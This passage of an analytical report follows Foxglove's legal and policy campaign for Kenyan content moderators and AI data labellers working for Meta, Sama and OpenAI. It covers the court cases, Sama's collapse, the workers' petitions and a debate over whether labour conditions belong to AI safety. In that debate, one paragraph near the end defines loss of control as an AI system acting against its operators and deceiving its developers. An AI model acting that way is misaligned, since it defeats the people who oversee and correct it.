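In August 2023 the parties agreed to confidential settlement talks, and Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga was due to mediate them. The talks collapsed in October. Foxglove accused Meta and Sama of making "very little attempt to address core issues", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said that the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to accept accountability. Outsiders cannot check either account because the talks were confidential. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision that Meta could face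 a claim in Kenya, as The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reported. Both cases could then go to trial.

Nothias described the two cases as ongoing in March 2026, and neither appears to have reached judgment since. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama in a separate lawsuit, or 120 million for each moderator. More than four years after Motaung sued, no Kenyan court is known to have decided after a trial that Meta employed the moderators, that it ordered the alleged blacklisting, or that the work made them ill.

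### The move to Ghana

Foxglove says that Meta responded to the June 2023 order by leaving Kenya and moving the work to Accra, where Majorel ran the site. This move provides a rough test of the control argument. Similar problems should appear under another supplier in another country if Meta's rules and targets cause the harm, but not if Sama was simply a bad employer.

In Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana*, moderators in Accra say they sometimes had to judge a video in 20 seconds, needed a manager's permission to step away after seeing something traumatic, and depended on performance bonuses for much of their pay. They say a screen displayed a daily message thanking them for protecting Meta's platforms, but managers told them to call Meta "the client". They also complain of shared rooms, unreliable water and electricity, and managers who followed them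 into the toilets.

The complaints about targets and software fit Foxglove's theory, since moderators in Nairobi attributed the same features to Meta. The housing and the behaviour of managers point more towards Majorel, and Foxglove's account does not show that Meta controlled either. Low margins across the outsourcing industry could also produce similar conditions without instructions from a client. The evidence is also one-sided, since Foxglove gathered this testimony while preparing and raising money for a legal challenge. Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, has rejected the complaints about care and housing.

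The Ghana example also shows a weakness in Foxglove's strategy. The Kenyan court could order Meta to keep the moderators' contracts in force, but it could not make Meta keep buying moderation in Kenya. Majorel had warned the court that the order might put its new recruits in Nairobi out of work. If Foxglove's account is right, Meta's departure is the clearest evidence for the objection that litigation causes workers to lose their jobs, although the jobs appear to have moved to Ghana.

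### The layoffs of 2026

The 1,108 people who lost their jobs at Sama in 2026 worked mainly on AI data, since Sama had given up moderation in March 2023. The roughly 260 people who lost their jobs in 2023 were moderators. Press accounts disagree about what the 2026 group did. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* describes employees who moderated posts and labelled data at the same time, while TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* calls the contract "content and data annotation". But Sama told the Kenyan court in 2023 that its moderation and annotation contracts with Meta were separate, with different tools, job descriptions and qualifications. *Kenya* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023) reports that Meta first hired Sama to label data in 2017 and added moderation within two years.

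Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that most of the 1,108 workers were on the programme that Meta had ended, and that Sama had tried to keep it. Shopifreaks reports that the workers received six days' notice, a month after Meta had paused the work over footage from its smart glasses. HapaKenya (2026) suggests that Meta may have wanted to distance itself from the place where people reviewed that footage.

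In November, Perrigo reported on a letter in which Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blames the lawsuits, though it has an interest in blaming its opponents. The lawsuits probably contributed to its failure, but there is better evidence that losing Meta's business did. The lawsuits must have cost Sama money and may have put off clients, and in 2023 it warned the court that continuing to employ the moderators would strain a business with 3,000 other staff. But Sama went on labelling data for Meta for three years after the moderators sued, and more than 1,000 jobs were lost after Meta decided to end that contract. The immediate trigger seems to have been newspaper reports about the glasses.

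Meta has ended large contracts elsewhere too. In Barcelona, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after losing its moderation contract with Meta, under terms agreed with the main unions. A smaller union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it alleges were retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of those workers had already begun legal action over pay, so the case does not show whether Meta would have ended the contract if nobody had sued. Meta's shift towards AI moderation is another possible explanation for the cuts.

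Sama's liquidation strengthens Foxglove's practical point that a contractor is a poor target for claims. Former moderators who win against Sama may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever remains, while Meta could pay easily. That does not prove that Meta owes them anything, since a customer does not normally become liable for a failed supplier's debts, but it makes the unresolved question of who employed them more important. In June 2023 Ongaya ordered Meta and Sama to pay the moderators' legal costs "jointly or severally" (Mc Laughlin, 2023), so the moderators could recover the full amount from either company. If the trial court treats damages in the same way, Meta could have to pay Sama's share as well as its own. If it finds that Sama was the only employer, the moderators may collect very little even if they win.

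## Foxglove's policy demands and their reception in AI ethics and safety

A judgment against Meta would help the moderators who sued, but workers at other outsourcing firms would still have to bring their own cases. Foxglove and the workers it supports have also asked governments to change the rules. The detailed demands come mostly from the workers, while Foxglove's own statements are broader.

### The petition's reforms

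In July 2023, four former ChatGPT labellers petitioned Kenya's National Assembly for an inquiry into Sama and OpenAI. Musau reports that they also asked the Public Petitions Committee to examine other firms in Kenya that moderate content or do AI work for companies such as Meta, TikTok, Google and Microsoft. They wanted the committee to question the labour ministry's role in protecting these workers, and said that firms that contribute to exploitation should lose their licences.

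They wanted Parliament to change the law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, extend the Employment Act's protection to outsourced workers, and recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. The last change could matter even if the courts find that Meta did not employ anyone in Nairobi, because safety duties can also fall on whoever occupies a workplace.

Foxglove backed the petition, but its own request was much less specific. Martha Dark told ITWeb Africa that she hoped Kenyan MPs would make "urgent reforms to the outsourcing model", without saying what should replace it. James Oyange, the former TikTok moderator, went further, telling Hendrix (2023) in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* that companies such as Meta and OpenAI should stop outsourcing "such delicate work" because an outsourcing firm will care only about profit.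 That amounts to a demand for direct employment, which would end the dispute over who the employer is, but moderators would still have to watch the same videos.

The petition appears to have achieved little. The EastAfrican's *More Kenyans take up dispute-riven tech jobs* noted that there had been no public inquest or known policy review. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025) has 87 entries up to July 2025, and none concerns Sama or OpenAI. The petition numbers have gaps, so this does not prove that the Assembly rejected the labellers' petition. The Assembly did deal with petitions on similar subjects. A committee reported on a 2023 petition to ban TikTok, and motorcycle riders who work through apps got a committee report within about five months of asking for legal protection in September 2024.

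Meanwhile, the chair of the Kenyan parliament's technology committee visited Sama in April 2024, and the committee promised legal reforms to win Kenya a larger share of the $262 billion global outsourcing market (Adar, 2024, *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity*).

### The letter to President Biden

In May 2024, Kenya's president, William Ruto, made a state visit to Washington while the two countries were negotiating a Strategic Trade and Investment Partnership. Foxglove coordinated an open letter to President Biden from 97 data labellers, moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi. All four of the 2023 petitioners signed it, and 25 people signed anonymously. In Foxglove's *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024), the workers made four requests:

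1. American negotiators should consult workers in the technology supply chain and publish draft texts.
2. Any agreement should prevent union busting and bind American companies to the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), with serious penalties.
3. American courts should be able to hold the companies accountable for labour and human rights violations abroad.
4. The negotiations should respect Kenya's constitution and sovereignty.

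The third request is the most relevant to the Kenyan lawsuits, in which Meta spent years disputing whether a Kenyan court could hear the claims. A right to sue in the United States would give workers another forum, which they would keep even if the client moved its work to another country.

Some of the letter's factual claims need qualification. The workers wrote that Meta continued to ignore an order to pay the dismissed moderators, but the Kenyan court had declined five months earlier to hold Meta in contempt. They also complained that Remotasks, Scale AI's labelling platform, left Kenya without paying people. Scale AI later said that it had paid for all completed tasks and had closed accounts for breaches of its rules, Rojas reported for the news agency AFP in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*.

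In its own announcement, *We need jobs*, Foxglove asked Biden to make sure the partnership required American technology companies to obey international law. It also accused Ruto's government of failing to enforce Kenyan labour law against them. As evidence, it said that a representative of Kenya's attorney general had spoken in support of Meta at a Court of Appeal hearing that week. Biden is not known to have replied publicly to the workers, and he left office in January 2025 without concluding the partnership.

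### "Modern day slavery"

The workers told Biden that their conditions "amount to modern day slavery". Foxglove did not repeat the phrase in its announcement. "Modern slavery" has no single definition in international law, but forced labour does. The ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines it as work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which the person has not volunteered. The penalty can be non-violent, such as a threat to report a migrant to the authorities. Low pay and traumatic work do not meet this definition on their own, however serious they are.

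The moderators' best argument is that a person who accepts a job as a customer service representative has not freely agreed to watch beheadings. Daniel Motaung makes this argument in his lawsuit, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. He alleges that Sama and Meta used misleading job advertisements, that this amounted to forced labour, and that bringing in workers from other African countries under false pretences amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

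People who were deceived at recruitment may still have been able to leave once they knew what the job was. Foreign moderators were in the weakest position because their right to stay in Kenya depended on their work. Sonia Kgomo, one of the dismissed moderators, told Hendrix that many of their permits had expired and that they probably could not afford a flight home. But she was describing the months after Sama stopped employing them, so her account is evidence of hardship more than of compulsion to work. Evidence that managers had threatened the immigration status of moderators who tried to resign would be much stronger.

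The phrase fits the ChatGPT labellers less well, since some of them were sorry to lose the work, which suggests they wanted to stay. It also fits Remotasks poorly. Withholding wages to stop people leaving may be forced labour, but these workers complained that the platform had shut them out. Forced labour is therefore a serious but unproven allegation about some migrant moderators, and a poor legal description of data work in general.

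The press nevertheless focused on the letter's phrase "modern day slavery", which Wired, Quartz, Futurism and The Hill all put in their headlines.

### Jobs, and a bill to protect client companies

Ruto had campaigned on creating jobs, and his government hoped American technology companies would supply many of them. The main objection to the workers' demands is that stricter rules would drive those companies away. Meta's move to Ghana after the June 2023 ruling is some evidence for this, and a separate case shows why a company might leave.

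Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, are suing Meta in Nairobi, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed the case. Having moderators in Kenya thus exposed Meta to claims unrelated to their employment. A cautious company could conclude that buying moderation elsewhere is safer.

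Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 responds to this concern by limiting client companies' liability towards the employees of outsourcing firms. In 2025, 35 moderators, ride-hailing drivers and other technology workers challenged it in the High Court, with support from The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation. Nderi (2025) reports in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* that they allege Meta and Sama lobbied for protection after losing their appeal in September 2024. They also say that President Ruto promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless the bill passed.

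If the companies did threaten to leave, that suggests they wrote part of the government's policy, as the workers complain, but also that some jobs may have been at risk. Companies can easily make such a threat without meaning it, however, so it is weak evidence of how many jobs would be lost.

The workers' legal argument is narrower than their complaint. They say the Senate passed the bill without allowing the public to take part, and they asked the court to stop the National Assembly from considering it. Even if they won, the Senate could hold hearings and pass the same text again. The court set a hearing for October 2025, and no outcome is publicly known. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers have separately asked the government to amend three clauses they say favour foreign investors.

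In July 2026 the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, told the Assembly that a clause redefining "employee" and "employer" would bring remote and outsourced workers within the Employment Act. He presented it as a way to create jobs, because the existing Act assumes a letter of appointment and a physical office (Rotich, 2026, *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers*). Rotich does not name the bill, so it is unclear whether it is the one the workers challenged. The clause's wording matters to Foxglove's case because the June 2023 ruling relied on the Act's broad definition of an employer. A new definition that covered only the outsourcing firm would give workers clearer rights against that firm but make it harder to bring claims against the client.

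Foxglove answers that everyone wants more jobs in Kenya, "but not at any cost", since work that ruins young people's health leaves them unable to contribute to the continent's future. The workers used almost the same words in their letter to Biden. Richard Mathenge, one of the 2023 petitioners, told Wangari that attracting investors was good as long as working conditions were decent.

This answers the claim that any job is better than none, but not the claim that the jobs would leave. Answering that claim requires rules that apply to the client company wherever it buys labour, as the workers' request about American courts would if granted. A European directive that requires companies to monitor human rights in their supply chains could have a similar effect. Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament, told Rojas that it could help data labellers, but member states have been questioning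 it.

The Oversight Lab issued its own demands in a November 2026 public statement, *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, it wants compensation for the affected data workers, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The 2023 petitioners had also sought investigations and regulation, but they did not list compensation among their reforms. Compensation has become more urgent now that Sama is liquidating. Like Foxglove, The Oversight Lab objects that workers have to pursue the contractor instead of the client. But Kenya's regulation of outsourcing could not by itself stop Meta from buying the work in Ghana.

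### The union and the labs' own standards

Workers have also tried to bargain with the companies directly. In May 2023, moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to form a union, with the support of the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. One of them said in *We Resolved to Unionize at a Landmark Summit in Nairobi* (Mugisha, 2023) that their aim was to "unionize, litigate and rectify". Seven months later, Kgomo still described herself as one of the people trying to form the union.

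The demands on pay and care are clearest in Motaung's lawsuit, which Foxglove supports. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, he wants the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees, protection for the moderators' right to unionise, and an independent audit. Equal treatment with Meta's staff is a far more ambitious demand than a living wage, and no court has ordered it.

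Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that, in a separate case, a court ruled that outsourced workers in Kenya may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. But they can benefit from an agreement only where a union has negotiated one.

Data labellers in Nairobi have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in October 2025. It was preparing a code of conduct that would give labellers an employment contract with "equitable pay", breaks, freedom of association, and psychological support when they handle harmful material. Rojas compared such demands with what the AI companies say they already require:

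| Company | Standard it states | Related dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pay of at least $16 an hour; rules on wellbeing for workers who handle sensitive content | Its supplier Surge AI faces legal action in the United States |
| OpenAI | Rules on safety, fair pay, non-discrimination and workers' rights, with action against suppliers that break them | Former labellers' complaints about Sama |
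| Google | A code of conduct and regular audits | Its contractor GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people after some complained about pay and conditions |
| Scale AI (a supplier) | At least the local minimum wage; warnings before sensitive tasks and freedom to stop them | American lawsuits over unpaid wages and traumatic content |

Anthropic's pay requirement is the easiest to test because it specifies an amount. That amount is 11 to 12 times what the junior ChatGPT labellers took home, and more than the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama. If suppliers in low-wage countries pay it, it would meet much of Foxglove's complaint about pay. But the requirement needs effective checks, and Rojas does not report how Anthropic verifies what individual labellers receive.

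Google's position shows the limit of voluntary standards. Google says it audits its suppliers, but when the GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs, its spokesman said that GlobalLogic, "as the employer", was responsible for their conditions. Meta used the same defence in Kenya. None of these standards gives workers the right to bring a claim against the client company.

Foxglove's campaign may have encouraged companies to describe their standards, since OpenAI mentioned its own when ITWeb Africa asked about the petition. OpenAI may have had those standards already, so its answer does not show that the petition led to them.

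### How far Foxglove's influence can be traced

The reception of the Biden letter is the easiest to trace. Foxglove coordinated the letter, newspapers reported it, and the OECD then recorded it in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *African AI Workers Demand Fair Labor Practices from US Tech Giants*, classifies the workers' allegations as an "AI incident". An AI system wrote that assessment from press coverage, and the OECD warns against treating it as the organisation's official view. The entry is therefore evidence that the letter received publicity, but it does not independently confirm the allegations.

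The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on data policy, also cited the letter in 2024 when it urged the incoming British government to put labour rights at the centre of its AI safety agenda. The ODI wanted Britain to use its influence abroad to improve conditions for labellers and moderators. It did not name Foxglove, and it also drew on TIME's reporting and other investigations.

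The ODI said the European Union's Platform Work Directive covers data workers and gives them a presumption of employment. Chaibi, who helped pass the directive, told Rojas that it does not mention click workers. Both could be right, since the directive might cover labellers as platform workers without naming their job. Either way, it does little for someone labelling images in Nairobi, because it applies to workers in Europe.

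Others made much the same argument without visible help from Foxglove. In September 2023, American lawmakers wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI, to demand answers about their data workers. "Tech companies must not build AI on the backs of exploited workers," they said (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). Perrigo's investigation for TIME had appeared that January, six months before Foxglove backed the petition on ChatGPT, and is at least as likely as Foxglove's work to have prompted the lawmakers.

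Researchers and unions came to the subject independently of Foxglove. Fairwork began assessing Sama at the company's invitation and at first awarded it no points. The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed click workers from 30 countries for a book, and UNI Global Union published a study of AI's "hidden workforce" in 2025. After Sama's layoffs, the labour rights group Equidem accused Meta, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, of a strategy to "cut contractual ties and walk away". Foxglove has had most influence as an organiser, by helping workers to sue, publish and speak to journalists. It did not originate the idea of hidden labour, and its contribution to the idea's spread is impossible to measure.

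### Is this a question of AI safety?

Before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They objected that the summit excluded the people and workers most affected by AI and focused on remote "existential risks". Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names the ODI, Amnesty International, Privacy International and the Trades Union Congress among the signatories, but not Foxglove.

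The letter, like Foxglove, addresses present harms, but its examples are people whom an algorithm dismisses from a job or unfairly profiles for a loan, not the labellers who help to make AI systems. The letter is therefore weak evidence that Foxglove's argument had reached the debate on AI safety.

At a workshop in Nairobi in April 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance and the British consultancy Careful Industries invited participants, including the Data Labelers Association, to consider whether an AI system was safely made as well as safe to use. By that standard, a chatbot that never shows its users a description of child abuse isn't fully safe if the people who trained its filter developed PTSD. OpenAI lent this idea some support when it credited its annotators in Kenya with "efforts to ensure the safety of AI systems".

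In their letter to Biden, the workers also made the practical argument that good moderation and labelling need experience and knowledge of local languages, which companies lose when they dismiss people for seeking better conditions. A tired labeller with two minutes for a long passage will probably make more mistakes, and a classifier trained on those labels learns to repeat them. Working conditions would then affect product safety too, but nobody has measured how much Sama's conditions affected ChatGPT's filter.

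The opposing view is that labour conditions are a separate question from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A company could pay every labeller well and still build such a system. Labour inspectors and unions can address exploitation but have no special means of detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the summit's emphasis on catastrophic risks by saying that their consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they occurred. His argument was about priorities and does not imply that present harms are unimportant.

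Writers on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have also discussed the Kenyan labellers. On an alignment forum, a news summary's author noted that OpenAI's labellers earned less than $2 an hour but more than a supposed Nairobi average of $0.50. A reader objected that paying above the market rate did not make the conditions acceptable, given the reports of trauma. The author agreed, rewrote the summary and called the matter "a serious issue". Both treated it as a question of how an AI company should behave, without suggesting that better conditions would make its models easier to control.

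The two views conflict mainly over what "AI safety" should cover and who should receive its money and attention. The British government had put £100 million into a taskforce to evaluate the safety of AI models. Testing models for dangerous behaviour would not show how the people who labelled their training data were treated, so a government that wanted to know would also have to inspect the suppliers.
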